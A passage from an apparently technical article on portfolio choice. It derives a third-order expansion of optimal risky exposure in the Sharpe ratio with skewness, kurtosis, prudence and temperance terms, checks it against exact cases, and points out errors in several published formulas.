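The averages in this equation are moments around zero, whereas skewness and kurtosis describe deviations from the mean. To convert them, substitute kμ + y for x, multiply out the powers and use E y = 0:

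- E x = kμ
- E x² = σ² + k²μ²
- E x³ = sσ³ + 3kμσ² + k³μ³
- E x⁴ = κσ⁴ + 4kμsσ³ + 6k²μ²σ² + k⁴μ⁴

The second moment contains the squared mean, k²μ², and the third moment contains 3kμσ², which is present even when the return is symmetric. Both terms are easy to overlook, but they remain in the final formula.

### Solving for one power of k at a time

The powers of the exposure are

α² = c₁²k² + 2c₁c₂k³ + … and α³ = c₁³k³ + …

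Multiplying these by the moments, and dropping anything beyond k³, gives the following coefficients.

| Product | Coefficient of k | Coefficient of k² | Coefficient of k³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E x | μ | 0 | 0 |
| α·E x² | c₁σ² | c₂σ² | c₃σ² + c₁μ² |
| α²·E x³ | 0 | c₁²sσ³ | 2c₁c₂sσ³ + 3c₁²μσ² |
| α³·E x⁴ | 0 | 0 | c₁³κσ⁴ |

Under the first-order condition, the four rows, weighted by 1, −A, ½AP and −(1/6)APT, sum to zero. This holds for every small k, so the weighted sum of each column must also be zero.

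**The k column.** Here μ − Ac₁σ² = 0, so

c₁ = μ/(Aσ²).

Since m = kμ, the term c₁k is m/(Aσ²), which is the usual rule.

**The k² column.** Here −Ac₂σ² + ½AP·c₁²sσ³ = 0. Dividing by Aσ² and putting in c₁ gives

c₂ = ½Psσ·c₁² = ½Ps·μ²/(A²σ³).

**The k³ column.** This one has five pieces:

−A(c₃σ² + c₁μ²) + ½AP(2c₁c₂sσ³ + 3c₁²μσ²) − (1/6)APT·c₁³κσ⁴ = 0.

Dividing by Aσ² and solving for c₃,

c₃ = Psσ·c₁c₂ + (3/2)Pμ·c₁² − (1/6)PTκσ²·c₁³ − c₁μ²/σ².

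Now put in c₁ and c₂. The four terms become, in the same order,

- ½P²s²·μ³/(A³σ⁴)
- (3/2)P·μ³/(A²σ⁴)
- −(1/6)PTκ·μ³/(A³σ⁴)
- −μ³/(Aσ⁴)

All four share the factor μ³/(Aσ⁴). Taking it out leaves only ratios of the preference coefficients, p = P/A and t = T/A:

c₃ = μ³/(Aσ⁴) · [½p²s² + (3/2)p − (1/6)ptκ − 1].

To finish, multiply the whole series by Aσ and write S for the Sharpe ratio kμ/σ. The result is

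**Aσα = S + ½psS² + [½p²s² + (3/2)p − (1/6)ptκ − 1]S³ + …**

The left side is the standard deviation of final wealth, σα, multiplied by absolute risk aversion, A. Wealth is in dollars and A is per dollar, so the product is a pure number, like everything on the right. Dividing both sides by Aσ gives α, the exposure in dollars. Skewness and prudence first appear at order S², and kurtosis and temperance at order S³.

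The parameter k has dropped out because it only ever appeared multiplied by μ. Its scale is arbitrary, since making μ ten times larger would turn k = 1 into k = 1/10 for the same asset, so the distance from zero risk should be measured by S instead. This partly answers Whelan's objection that Gollier's method finds the slope of α(k) at k = 0 and uses it at k = 1, with no limit on the error of going "this far away". Whelan is right that the derivation doesn't bound the error, and for some combinations of utility and return the series is a poor approximation even at a modest S.

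### Checking the formula against exact solutions

This derivation has many parts, so it needs to be tested against cases where the first-order condition has an exact solution. There are three such cases, and the bracketed coefficient of S³ differs in each.

**CARA utility with a normal return.** For a normal x, the average of −e^(−aαx) is −e^(−aαm + ½a²α²σ²). The investor minimizes the exponent by choosing α = m/(aσ²), so the usual rule, Aσα = S, is exact. In the expansion, p = t = 1, s = 0 and κ = 3, so the S² term vanishes and the bracket is 3/2 − ½ − 1 = 0.

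**Quadratic utility with any return.** Marginal utility is 1 − bW, so the first-order condition is m(1 − bw) = bα·E x². Since A = b/(1 − bw) and E x² = σ² + m²,

α = m/(A(σ² + m²)), or Aσα = S/(1 + S²) = S − S³ + …

The expansion has p = 0, which removes every term in the bracket except the −1. Whelan derives this solution for many assets at once and remarks that textbooks leave it out. Textbooks usually stop after showing that expected utility depends only on the mean and variance.

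**Log utility with an even coin.** Let x be m + σ or m − σ with equal probability. Marginal utility is 1/W, so

(m + σ)/(w + α(m + σ)) + (m − σ)/(w + α(m − σ)) = 0.

Clearing the fractions leaves 2mw + 2α(m² − σ²) = 0, and so

α = wm/(σ² − m²), or Aσα = S/(1 − S²) = S + S³ + …

Here p = 2, t = 3, s = 0 and κ = 1, so the bracket is 3 − 1 − 1 = +1.

None of these cases tests the two terms that contain skewness. A lopsided coin does. For a return with two outcomes and skewness s, the kurtosis is always 1 + s², and the same steps with log utility give

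Aσα = S/(1 − sS − S²) = S + sS² + (1 + s²)S³ + …

In the expansion, ½ps equals s. The bracket is 2s² + 3 − (1 + s²) − 1 = 1 + s², as expected.

These checks confirm the coefficients, but they don't show how close the first three terms come to the exact answer for a particular asset. The table below adds the terms one at a time for the log investor and the four returns from the introduction, for which S is 0.2.

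| Shape of the return | Up to S | Up to S² | Up to S³ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even coin | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Rare loss | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Rare gain | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Long tails | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the rare loss, the S² term overshoots and the S³ term overcorrects slightly. Including both terms still reduces the error from 0.17 under the usual rule to 0.03.

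### Formulas in print that differ

Earlier work includes expansions up to the S² term. *Pure Higher-Order Effects in the Portfolio Choice Model* (Ñíguez, Paya and Peel, 2016) cites two earlier closed-form solutions that include the third moment, by Gustavo de Athayde and Renato Flôres (2004) and by Valeri Zakamouline and Steen Koekebakker (2009). It then extends Gollier's method to the third order, which brings in temperance. Its S and S² terms agree with the formula above, but one part of its third-order term does not.

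Write V for the variance and m₃ for the third central moment, so that m₃ = sσ³. In the exposure itself, the part of the third-order term that contains prudence alone should be

(3/(2V²))·(P/A²)·m³.

Ñíguez and colleagues have 4/(3V²) + m₃/(6V³) in place of 3/(2V²). Their two terms can't be added because they have different units. Recording returns in percent instead of fractions multiplies V by 10⁴ and m₃ by 10⁶. The first term then shrinks by a factor of 10⁸ and the second by only 10⁶, so the result would depend on the units used for returns.

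The error also shows up for a CARA investor with a normal return, where using 4/3 in place of 3/2 makes the bracket −1/6 instead of 0. It comes from the appendix, where the third derivative of the first-order condition has E y³ + 8E y² where 9E y² belongs. The coefficient is 9 because the third moment contains 3kμσ², which the Taylor series multiplies by ½ and differentiating k³ three times multiplies by 6. For a symmetric return the error has little effect. At S = 0.2 it lowers the CARA investor's exposure by less than 1%.

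Georgescu and Fono (2019), in *A portfolio choice problem in the framework of expected utility operators*, derived the same expansion for returns that are fuzzy numbers, which give each value a degree of possibility between 0 and 1 instead of a probability. The algebra hardly changes, because it only requires averaging to be linear and to allow differentiation inside the average. Georgescu's earlier paper, *The effect of prudence on the optimal allocation* (2018), stops at the second order and has the correct ½psS² term.

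The third-order formula has the correct 3/(2V²), but the temperance term contains T/P where it should have TP. The authors divide u'''' by u'' and call the result T/P. In fact

u''''/u'' = (u''''/u''')·(u'''/u'') = (−T)(−P) = TP.

For CARA utility with a normal return, the paper's third-order term vanishes only if a happens to equal 1. The error also appears in the paper's power utility example, where every term is proportional to wealth except the temperance term, which is proportional to wealth cubed. A CRRA investor's risky share doesn't depend on her wealth, so the temperance term should be proportional to wealth too.

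Whelan proposes a different correction, which is mathematically sound but easy to misapply. He truncates the utility series after the second-derivative term, solves the resulting problem exactly, and gets the usual rule divided by 1 + S². This is the solution for an investor with quadratic utility. For any other investor, it includes the −1 from the bracket but omits the other S³ terms, which are just as large.

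His example uses a relative risk aversion of 3, a mean excess return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%. The usual rule gives a risky share of 0.417, and his correction lowers it to 0.392. But if the return takes two equally likely values, the CRRA investor's exact share is 0.434, so the correction moves the share in the wrong direction. With no skewness and a kurtosis of 3, the full expansion gives 0.414, which is still much closer to the usual rule than to his correction. For log utility with those same moments, the bracket is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, so dividing by 1 + S² happens to be correct to third order.

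### Shrinking the risk itself

Before Gollier, Paul Samuelson had approached the problem from another direction in a paper of 1970. Chabi-Yo, Leisen and Renault (2007), in *Implications of Asymmetry Risk for Portfolio Analysis and Asset Pricing*, describe his method and extend it. With one risky asset, it amounts to writing the excess return as

x = h²a + hz,

where z has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, a is a constant, and h sets the scale of the risk. The standard deviation is now h and the mean is h²a. As h falls, the asset becomes safer and its premium disappears, but the premium disappears faster. One motivation comes from continuous-time finance. Over a short holding period, the mean return is proportional to the length of the period, and the standard deviation to its square root.

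The usual rule gives h²a/(Ah²) = a/A, whatever the value of h. So in this scheme the exposure doesn't shrink to nothing as the risk vanishes. It tends to a/A, and the higher terms show how it departs from that limit:

α = (1/A)·{a + ½ps·a²h + [½p²s² + (3/2)p − (1/6)ptκ − 1]·a³h² + …}

These are the terms of the earlier formula, rewritten. For the asset with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 25%, a is 0.8 and h is 0.25. For the log investor facing the rare loss, the formula gives 0.80 − 0.24 + 0.10, or 0.66 when rounded only at the end, the same result as before.

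The agreement isn't a coincidence. Let z = y/σ be the standardized surprise and let β = ασ be the standard deviation of final wealth. Then αx = β(S + z), and the first-order condition becomes

E[(S + z)·u'(w + β(S + z))] = 0.

For a given utility function, safe wealth and shape of return, β depends on the mean and standard deviation of the return only through S. Gollier lowers S by lowering the mean, and Samuelson by lowering the mean and standard deviation together, but both move along the same curve β(S). The two approaches differ only in the exposure, α = β/σ. Gollier keeps σ fixed, so α goes to zero with β. In Samuelson's case σ shrinks at the same pace as β, so α tends to a positive number.

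A published result obtained with Samuelson's scaling confirms the third-order term. Chabi-Yo, Ghysels and Renault (2008), in *On Portfolio Separation Theorems with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Attitudes towards Risk*, derived the demand for many assets by investors who may disagree about expected returns. They describe preferences by a "skew tolerance", which equals p/2, and a "kurtosis tolerance", which equals pt/3. For a single asset with a constant a, and with no disagreement, their expression reduces to

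2(p/2)²s² + 3(p/2) − ½(pt/3)κ − 1,

which is the same bracket.

Samuelson's scaling has one awkward feature. At h = 0 the risky asset is identical to the safe one, so every exposure is as good as every other, and the implicit function theorem doesn't apply. Guu and Judd (2001), in *Asymptotic methods for asset market equilibrium analysis*, dealt with this by using bifurcation methods, which handle equations whose solution is not unique at the starting point. For a single investor, the cure is simple. Putting x = h²a + hz into the first-order condition gives

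h²·[a·u' + α·u'' + terms that vanish with h] = 0.

Cancelling the h² leaves the bracket, which at h = 0 is zero only when α = a/A. Its derivative with respect to α is u'', which isn't zero, so the implicit function theorem applies again. Solving for equilibrium takes much more algebra because the asset's price is also unknown, and Guu and Judd used a computer for it.

Accounts differ on how much Samuelson proved. Judd and Leisen (2002), in *Equilibrium Open Interest*, an early draft on the demand for options, write that his analysis is valid only for the limit, and that the bifurcation method made the higher-order terms rigorous. The 2007 paper, which Leisen also co-wrote, credits Samuelson with a theorem on the higher-order terms too.

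Gollier's scaling is simpler for one investor and one asset with a known mean. Samuelson's is convenient for whole markets, where investors must together hold all the risky assets however small the risk becomes, and prices adjust until they do. *A Two-Period Model with Portfolio Choice* (Rabitsch and Stepanchuk, 2014) gives an example in which two CRRA investors, one twice as risk averse as the other, together own a single stock. As the risk goes to zero, the less risk-averse investor's share approaches two thirds, whatever the shape of the return distribution.

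Rabitsch and Stepanchuk then gave the stock the moments of various regional share indices and solved the model numerically. For the index of the Pacific region excluding Japan, which had a skewness of −2.3 and a kurtosis of 22, the less risk-averse investor's true holding was 62.8%. The limit is off by almost four percentage points. Adding the skewness and kurtosis terms gives 64.3%, which cuts the error by more than half.

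## What each term says about the exposure

The expansion is easier to read as a correction to the usual rule:

α = m/(Aσ²) · {1 + ½psS + [½p²s² + (3/2)p − (1/6)ptκ − 1]S² + …}

Risk aversion, A, sets the scale of the exposure through the factor outside the braces. The investor's preferences appear inside the braces only through p and t, so we can vary prudence or temperance while holding A fixed, as we do below unless stated otherwise.

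### Two assets with opposite skewness

Suppose an investor has wealth of 1 and CRRA utility with γ = 3, and the safe return is zero. Her coefficients are A = 3, p = 4/3 and t = 5/3. She can buy one of two assets.

| Asset | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | +56% with probability 0.1 | −4% with probability 0.9 | +2.67 |
| Crash | +8% with probability 0.9 | −52% with probability 0.1 | −2.67 |

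Both assets have a mean of 2%, a standard deviation of 18% and a kurtosis of 8.11. Their Sharpe ratio is 1/9, and the usual rule gives an exposure of 0.02/(3 × 0.0324) = 0.206 to either one.

With only two outcomes, the first-order condition has an exact solution. Marginal utility is W^(−3), so for the jackpot asset the condition is

0.1 × 0.56 × (1 + 0.56α)^(−3) = 0.9 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.04α)^(−3).

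Collecting the wealth terms on one side gives

[(1 + 0.56α)/(1 − 0.04α)]³ = 0.056/0.036 = 1.556.

The cube root of 1.556 is 1.1587, so 1 + 0.56α = 1.1587 × (1 − 0.04α), and α = 0.1587/0.6063 = 0.262.

For the crash asset, the same steps give [(1 + 0.08α)/(1 − 0.52α)]³ = 0.072/0.052 = 1.385. The cube root is 1.1146, so α = 0.1146/0.6596 = 0.174. She holds about 50% more of the jackpot asset than of the crash asset, although a mean-variance investor would treat the two as identical.

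### Prudence works through skewness first

The first-order condition weights each return by marginal utility. Relative to its value at safe wealth, the weight on a return x is

1 − Aαx + ½APα²x² − (1/6)APTα³x³ + …

The term with A shifts weight from gains to losses. The next term, which contains prudence, depends on x², so it adds weight to large returns of either sign. If the return is symmetric, the extra weight on large gains roughly offsets that on large losses, but if the return is skewed, most of the extra weight falls on one side.

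At an exposure of 0.206, prudence adds about 8% to the weight on the jackpot asset's 56% gain and almost nothing to the weight on its 4% loss. This raises the weighted average return, so the investor buys more. For the crash asset, prudence adds about 7% to the weight on the 52% loss, so she buys less.

In the expansion, the size of this effect is ½psS, as a fraction of the usual exposure. Here that is ½ × 4/3 × 2.67 × 1/9, or just under 20%. Exposure rises from 0.206 to 0.246 for the jackpot asset and falls to 0.165 for the crash asset. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, each unit of skewness would change the exposure by 10% for a CARA investor and 20% for a log investor.

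Despite its name, prudence does not necessarily mean taking less risk. The HARA family provides an exact illustration because it includes investors with the same A = 3 at safe wealth but different values of p.

| Utility | p | Exposure to jackpot asset | Exposure to crash asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| CARA, a = 3 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.181 |
| CRRA, γ = 3 | 4/3 | 0.262 | 0.174 |
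| Log of wealth above ⅔ | 2 | 0.298 | 0.160 |

The investor in the last row gets utility only from wealth above a floor of ⅔, which raises her risk aversion from 1 to 3 but leaves p at 2. Temperance also rises down the table, because HARA ties t to p, but the two columns move in opposite directions mainly because of prudence and skewness.

If the mean excess return is negative, the investor sells the asset short. The S² term keeps its sign, so a prudent investor sells less of a positively skewed asset than under the rule. When she is short, she loses money on the asset's rare large gains.

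Skewness also changes how strongly the exposure responds to the mean. The usual rule is proportional to m, but the skewness correction is proportional to m². Raising every return by 0.2 percentage points, so that the mean is 10% higher, increases the exact exposure to the jackpot asset by 13% and to the crash asset by only 8%. Ñíguez and colleagues tabulate these marginal effects for any utility function and point out that when skewness is negative, the usual rule exaggerates how much an increase in variance reduces the exposure.

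### The four parts of the third-order term

The bracket multiplying S² in the correction has four parts. For the two assets, they contribute the following amounts to the exposure.

| Term | Jackpot asset | Crash asset |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 0.2058 | 0.2058 |
| Prudence and skewness, ½ps | +0.0406 | −0.0406 |
| Feedback from skewness, ½p²s² | +0.0161 | +0.0161 |
| Prudence and the mean, (3/2)p | +0.0051 | +0.0051 |
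| Temperance and kurtosis, −(1/6)ptκ | −0.0076 | −0.0076 |
| Squared mean, −1 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 0.2574 | 0.1761 |
| Exact | 0.2617 | 0.1737 |

The successive approximations are therefore 0.206, 0.246 and 0.257 for the jackpot asset, and 0.206, 0.165 and 0.176 for the crash asset.

**Feedback from skewness.** The extra weight that prudence puts on large returns grows with the square of the exposure. An investor who has already cut her holding of the crash asset has less reason to cut it further, so the second-order correction cuts it too far. With the jackpot asset, buying more makes the skewness more valuable, so she buys a little more again. Both effects increase the exposure, which is why s enters as a square.

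**Prudence and the mean.** Prudence multiplies the average of x³, which is positive for a symmetric return with a positive mean. The even coin in the introduction paid +30% or −20%. Its skewness is zero, but its average cube is ½ × (0.027 − 0.008) = 0.0095 because the gain is larger than the loss. A prudent investor's weights favour the larger outcomes, which here are the gains.

**The squared mean.** The −1 comes from the average of x², which is σ² + m². Whelan explains that variance measures distance from the mean return, which is appropriate for choosing the mix of risky assets, but an investor deciding how far to move away from the safe asset needs the distance from an excess return of zero. This is the only part of the bracket that affects a quadratic investor's choice, and past a Sharpe ratio of 1 she responds to a higher mean by holding less of the risky asset.

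**Temperance and kurtosis.** The weight that contains temperance, −(1/6)APTα³x³, is positive for losses and negative for gains. It makes large losses count for more and large gains count for less, and both effects reduce the exposure. Multiplying the weight by the return gives x⁴, and hence the kurtosis. As long as P and m are positive, a higher T reduces the exposure at this order, in proportion to κ. When m is negative, a higher T reduces the short position.

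An asset with large skewness must also have high kurtosis, because κ is never below 1 + s². The jackpot and crash assets are at this minimum, 1 + 2.67² ≈ 8.11. Anyone who buys the jackpot asset for its skewness therefore also gets high kurtosis, which a temperate investor dislikes.

Prudence also appears in the temperance term, since the fourth derivative of utility is −APT·u'. If p rises while t stays fixed, the fourth derivative becomes more negative. For a symmetric return, the terms in the bracket that contain p add up to p(3/2 − tκ/6), so more prudence raises the exposure only if tκ is below 9. For a log investor facing a return with a kurtosis of 3, tκ is exactly 9. If the fourth derivative stays fixed instead of t, more prudence always raises the exposure to a symmetric asset.

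*Do investors dislike kurtosis?* gives the temperance term some support without relying on a series. Suppose two symmetric return distributions have the same mean and variance, but one has more probability near the centre and in the tails, and less in between. The paper proves that every risk-averse investor who is also prudent and temperate prefers the one with thinner tails. Such an investor dislikes the fat tails more than she likes the high peak. This result concerns which return she prefers, and does not by itself show how much she will hold.

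In *A Sharper Ratio*, Smetters and Zhang (2013) obtain similar signs for very short holding periods. When the mean excess return is positive, the value of an investment opportunity rises with skewness and falls with kurtosis. They state that both preferences reverse when the mean is negative, but only the preference for skewness does. The fourth power of a short position is positive, so kurtosis still harms a temperate investor.

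### When the return has the shape of a normal distribution

With s = 0 and κ = 3, the bracket becomes (3/2)p − ½pt − 1. Under HARA utility, t = 2p − 1, so

(3/2)p − ½p(2p − 1) − 1 = −p² + 2p − 1 = −(p − 1)².

For CRRA utility, p − 1 is 1/γ and the bracket is −1/γ². The usual rule therefore gives too high an exposure for all HARA investors except those with CARA utility, for whom p = 1. The excess is usually small. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the third-order correction lowers the exposure by 16% for a log investor, by 1.8% when γ = 3 and by 0.16% when γ = 10.

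Each part is much larger in magnitude than their sum. For γ = 3, the prudence part is +2, the temperance part is −1.11 and the squared mean contributes −1, so the bracket is −0.11. Including prudence but leaving out temperance would give a bracket of +1, which has the wrong sign and is nine times as large in magnitude.

Quadratic utility (p = 0) and log utility (p = 2) have the same bracket, −1, because (p − 1)² is symmetric around 1. The prudence and temperance parts are both zero for the quadratic investor and are +3 and −3 for the log investor, so in both cases they sum to zero and leave only the −1 from the squared mean.

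When the return is symmetric, a CRRA investor holds more than the usual rule gives only if kurtosis is somewhat below 3. The threshold is 2.7 for γ = 3 and 2 for log utility. The even coin has a kurtosis of 1, well below both.

Outside HARA, p alone does not determine the bracket. The sum of two CARA functions in the section on prudence and temperance has p = 1.25 and t = 1.4. Its bracket is 1.875 − 0.875 − 1 = 0, so the usual rule is correct to third order. A HARA investor with the same p would have t = 1.5 and a bracket of −0.06.

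### Why a higher γ does not isolate prudence

Ñíguez and colleagues illustrate their version of the expansion with American data. They take the moments of excess returns from the S&P 500 and three-month Treasury bills for 1926 to 2003. They compare the resulting portfolios with those of households in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, who held about 56% of their liquid wealth in risky assets. With relative risk aversion, prudence and temperance of 3, 4 and 5, the first-order share is 0.683 and the second-order share is 0.653.

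The table gives some of their other results, with the prudence ratio and the size of the second-order correction added.

| Relative coefficients | Prudence ratio p | First-order share | Second-order share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 2.050 | 1.913 | −6.7% |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1.33 | 0.683 | 0.653 | −4.4% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1.20 | 0.410 | 0.394 | −4.0% |
| 11, 12, 13 | 1.09 | 0.186 | 0.180 | −3.6% |

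The paper concludes that the risky share declines as risk aversion, prudence and temperance increase. The share does decline, but all three measures rise together in every row, as they must under CRRA utility, so the decline shows little about the effect of prudence. The first-order share is 2.05 divided by relative risk aversion. It does not include prudence, yet it accounts for nearly the whole decline.

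The correction for prudence gets smaller down the table, even though the coefficient of prudence rises from 2 to 12, because the correction depends on p, which falls towards 1. In each row the change is about −3.3% times p, which matches the term ½psS with negative skewness.

Raising relative prudence alone from 4 to 6, with relative risk aversion held at 3, increases the prudence ratio from 1.33 to 2 and lowers the second-order share from 0.653 to 0.638. Moving down one row, from (3, 4, 5) to (5, 6, 7), raises prudence by the same amount but lowers the share to 0.394. If skewness were positive, raising prudence alone would increase the share.

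A similar difficulty arises with the moments of the return, which rarely change one at a time. In *Flexible distribution functions, higher-order preferences and optimal portfolio allocation*, Niguez, Paya and colleagues (2019) propose using flexible distributions to identify what they call pure higher-order effects.

The 2016 article also reports a third-order share of 0.633 for the coefficients 3, 4 and 5, but this relies on the faulty coefficient of 4/3 described earlier. The article does not print the moments, but its results imply a Sharpe ratio of about 0.41, a skewness of −0.16 and a kurtosis of 2.6. With the correct coefficient, the share is about 0.659. The kurtosis is just below the threshold of 2.7 for γ = 3, so the third-order term raises the share slightly instead of lowering it.

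### A Sharpe ratio adjusted for skewness

The same terms help investors choose between risky assets. Fund managers often rank investments by the Sharpe ratio, which is 0.111 for both the jackpot and the crash asset. *Portfolio performance evaluation with generalized Sharpe ratios* (Zakamouline and Koekebakker, 2009) proposes a measure that accounts for higher moments. An earlier version, *Generalized Sharpe Ratios and Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Koekebakker and Zakamouline, 2007), derives the formula for skewness.

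The idea is to find how much sure money the chance to invest is worth. Up to third order in S, the gain in expected utility, divided by u', is

αm − ½Aα²σ² + (1/6)AP·α³sσ³.

We can substitute the usual rule, Aσα = S, without losing accuracy at this order, because expected utility is flat around the best exposure and a small mistake there costs very little. The result is

(1/(2A))·S²·(1 + ⅓psS).

Without skewness, this is S²/(2A), which is why the ordinary Sharpe ratio ranks assets in that case. With skewness, the quantity that takes its place is

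adjusted Sharpe ratio = S·√(1 + ⅓psS).

For the investor with γ = 3, the adjusted ratio is 0.118 for the jackpot asset and 0.104 for the crash asset. If her wealth is $100,000, the exact value of access is $240 for the jackpot asset and $183 for the crash asset. The adjusted ratio gives estimates of $233 and $179, and the ordinary Sharpe ratio gives $206 for both.

In the 2007 version, Koekebakker and Zakamouline write the prudence ratio for power utility as (γ − 1)/γ, in the notation used here, when it should be (γ + 1)/γ. The error has little effect on their applications, where they set the ratio to 1. This is exact for CARA utility and close for CRRA utility with a large γ.

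They tested the formula for a CARA investor, using a family of skewed, fat-tailed distributions. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the adjusted ratio was within about 1% of the exact value when skewness was 1 in either direction, and within about 6% when it was 2. At a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a skewness of 2, the error reached 28%. They therefore used curves fitted to exact solutions instead of the formula when they applied the ratio to funds.

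One application concerns managers who raise their Sharpe ratio by selling options, which brings in steady income in exchange for giving up large gains or bearing large losses. In a simulation, a stock alone had a Sharpe ratio of 0.63, and selling both call and put options on it raised this to 0.74. But the skewness fell from +0.5 to −2.4, and the adjusted ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.61.

They also ranked hedge fund indexes and concluded that correcting for skewness matters much more than correcting for kurtosis. That conclusion depends on counting only the kurtosis above the minimum that their family of distributions allows for a given skewness. For an index with a skewness of −3.4, this minimum is about 22, and their fitted curve already includes its effect. They therefore attribute much of the harm from fat tails to skewness.

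Because the adjusted ratio contains p, investors can disagree about which asset is better. The even coin from the introduction has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 25%. Suppose a second asset has the rare-gain shape, the same standard deviation and a mean of 4.7%. The coin's adjusted ratio is 0.200 for every investor, while the rare gain's is 0.197 for a CARA investor and 0.205 for a log investor. Exact solutions confirm that the CARA investor prefers the coin and the log investor prefers the rare gain.

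Smetters and Zhang prove that if returns can have any distribution, no ranking based on the distribution alone is correct for every HARA investor. They suggest that each fund publish several ratios, one for each of a few standard levels of risk aversion.

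## When the expansion fails

The crash and jackpot assets in the last section each had a Sharpe ratio of 1/9, and the three-term formula came within 2% of the exact exposure to each. Adding four percentage points to every return triples the Sharpe ratio, and the formula then fails for both.

### A higher Sharpe ratio with strong skewness

The crash asset now pays +12% with probability 0.9 and −48% otherwise. Its mean is 6%, its standard deviation is still 18%, and its skewness is still −2.67. For the investor with γ = 3 and wealth of 1, the first-order condition becomes

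[(1 + 0.12α)/(1 − 0.48α)]³ = 0.108/0.048 = 2.25,

so the exact exposure is 0.414. The last column of the table shows how much sure money each exposure would be worth to her if she had $100,000.

| Method | Exposure | Value to the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 0.617 | $910 |
| Up to S² | 0.251 | $1,150 |
| Up to S³ | 0.548 | $1,200 |
| Exact | 0.414 | $1,400 |

Each correction is about half as large as the usual exposure. Two more terms would bring the total to 0.300 and then 0.515. The totals alternate below and above 0.414 and converge to it very slowly.

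The jackpot asset now pays +60% with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. It never loses, so the investor would borrow without limit to buy it. The three-term formula nevertheless gives 1.28, which looks like an ordinary recommendation. The terms of the series are the same size as for the crash asset, but here they are all positive. The fourth term raises the total to 1.53, the fifth raises it to 1.74, and it keeps growing without limit. The full series therefore gives the correct answer, and the error comes from stopping after three terms.

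Both failures have the same cause. A power series in S converges only as far from zero as the nearest point, positive or negative, where the exposure becomes infinite. With the jackpot's shape, that point is S = 1/3, where the asset never loses. With the crash asset's shape, it is S = −1/3, where the asset never gains and the investor would sell it short without limit. The series therefore can't converge beyond S = +1/3 either. For log utility, the exact solution for two-outcome returns is Aσα = S/(1 − sS − S²). With a skewness s of −2.67, the denominator is zero at S = −1/3 and at S = 3.

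This suggests a quick check, which is to compare S with the distances from the mean to the best and worst outcomes, measured in standard deviations. If more wealth always raises utility, the series can't converge once S exceeds the smaller distance. For the crash asset the distances are 1/3 and 3, so the limit is 1/3, and S in the last section was a third of that. For the rare loss in the introduction the limit is 1/2, and S was 0.2, or 40% of the limit.

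The formula can be badly wrong before S reaches the limit. If the jackpot asset pays +59% or −1%, with the same probabilities as before, the exact exposure is 1.43 and the formula gives 0.94. This asset is close to an arbitrage, which offers a chance of gain with no risk of loss. Graf and Franke reach a similar condition for another shortcut, replacing an investor's HARA utility with a CRRA function of low risk aversion. The investor loses little from this substitution if her own risk aversion is higher than the CRRA function's and the market offers no approximate arbitrage.

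### Losses without a lower limit

A normal distribution gives some probability to losses of any size. If a CRRA investor holds any non-zero amount of an asset with normal returns, her wealth may be negative, where her utility function is undefined. Her expected utility is therefore defined only when her exposure is zero.

The formula uses only four moments, so it doesn't account for the possibility of ruin. With a mean of 6%, a standard deviation of 18% and γ = 3, it gives an exposure of 0.610. At that exposure, ruin requires a return more than nine standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about 2 in 10²¹. But if ruin has a utility of minus infinity, even that probability makes expected utility minus infinity.

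In this case it is sensible to doubt the normal distribution. A share can't lose more than its price, so with a safe return of zero, an exposure of 0.61 leaves the investor at least 39% of her wealth. The formula then gives a good answer for a return that is nearly normal but can't fall below −100%.

If the gross return is lognormal (its logarithm has a normal distribution), the price can fall arbitrarily close to zero but not below it. This floor doesn't protect an investor who borrows to buy the asset, so a CRRA investor who can't trade during the period will never hold more than her whole wealth in it. For a log investor and the same mean and standard deviation, the exact optimal share of wealth in the asset is 1, while the usual rule gives 1.85 and the three-term formula gives 1.97.

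CARA utility is defined at every level of wealth, positive or negative, but the expansion can fail for it too when the risk has long tails. For example, a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution and has a kurtosis of 4. The probability of a large loss falls as a power of its size, while the harm from the loss grows exponentially, so expected utility is minus infinity at any exposure except zero. The optimal exposure is therefore zero, but the formula only reduces the usual exposure by a fraction S²/6.

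### Rare losses that stay large

A risk can also be small because it is improbable, even though the loss itself is large. Ewald studies a risk of this kind to show that Pratt's approximation for the risk premium, ½Aσ², can stay wrong however small the variance becomes. A person loses a fixed amount a with probability q, and otherwise gains just enough to make the average zero. As q falls, the variance and every higher moment go to zero. The ratio of the true premium to Pratt's, however, tends to

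2[u(w) − u(w − a) − au'(w)] / (−a²u''(w)),

which is generally not 1. The numerator depends on the utility of wealth after the loss, and derivatives at w don't determine that.

For a log investor with $100 who might lose $50, the figures are as follows.

| Probability of the loss | True premium | Pratt's formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.04 | $1.39 | 1.47 |
| 1% | $0.194 | $0.126 | 1.54 |
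| 0.1% | $0.0193 | $0.0125 | 1.54 |

The error in dollars vanishes, but the true premium stays about 54% above Pratt's approximation. Ewald works out the CARA case, where the ratio of the true premium to Pratt's approximation is 2(e^(Aa) − 1 − Aa)/(Aa)². This ratio always exceeds 1, and it is 1.44 when Aa = 1.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't contradict Pratt. His derivation assumes that the third absolute central moment, the average of |ε|³, is of smaller order than the variance. In Ewald's sequence, the third absolute moment is about a³q and the variance is about a²q. Their ratio tends to a, not zero, so Pratt's condition excludes the example.

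Ewald quotes the condition and remarks that it fails even for a normal distribution, whose third absolute moment is of order σ³. This is a mistake, because σ³ is of smaller order than σ² when σ is small. For a normal distribution, E|ε|³ is about 1.6σ³, so dividing it by the variance gives about 1.6σ, which goes to zero with σ. Ewald also takes Pratt's remark that the third moment is ordinarily of order σ³ as an admission that the assumption usually fails, but that order is why the assumption usually holds.

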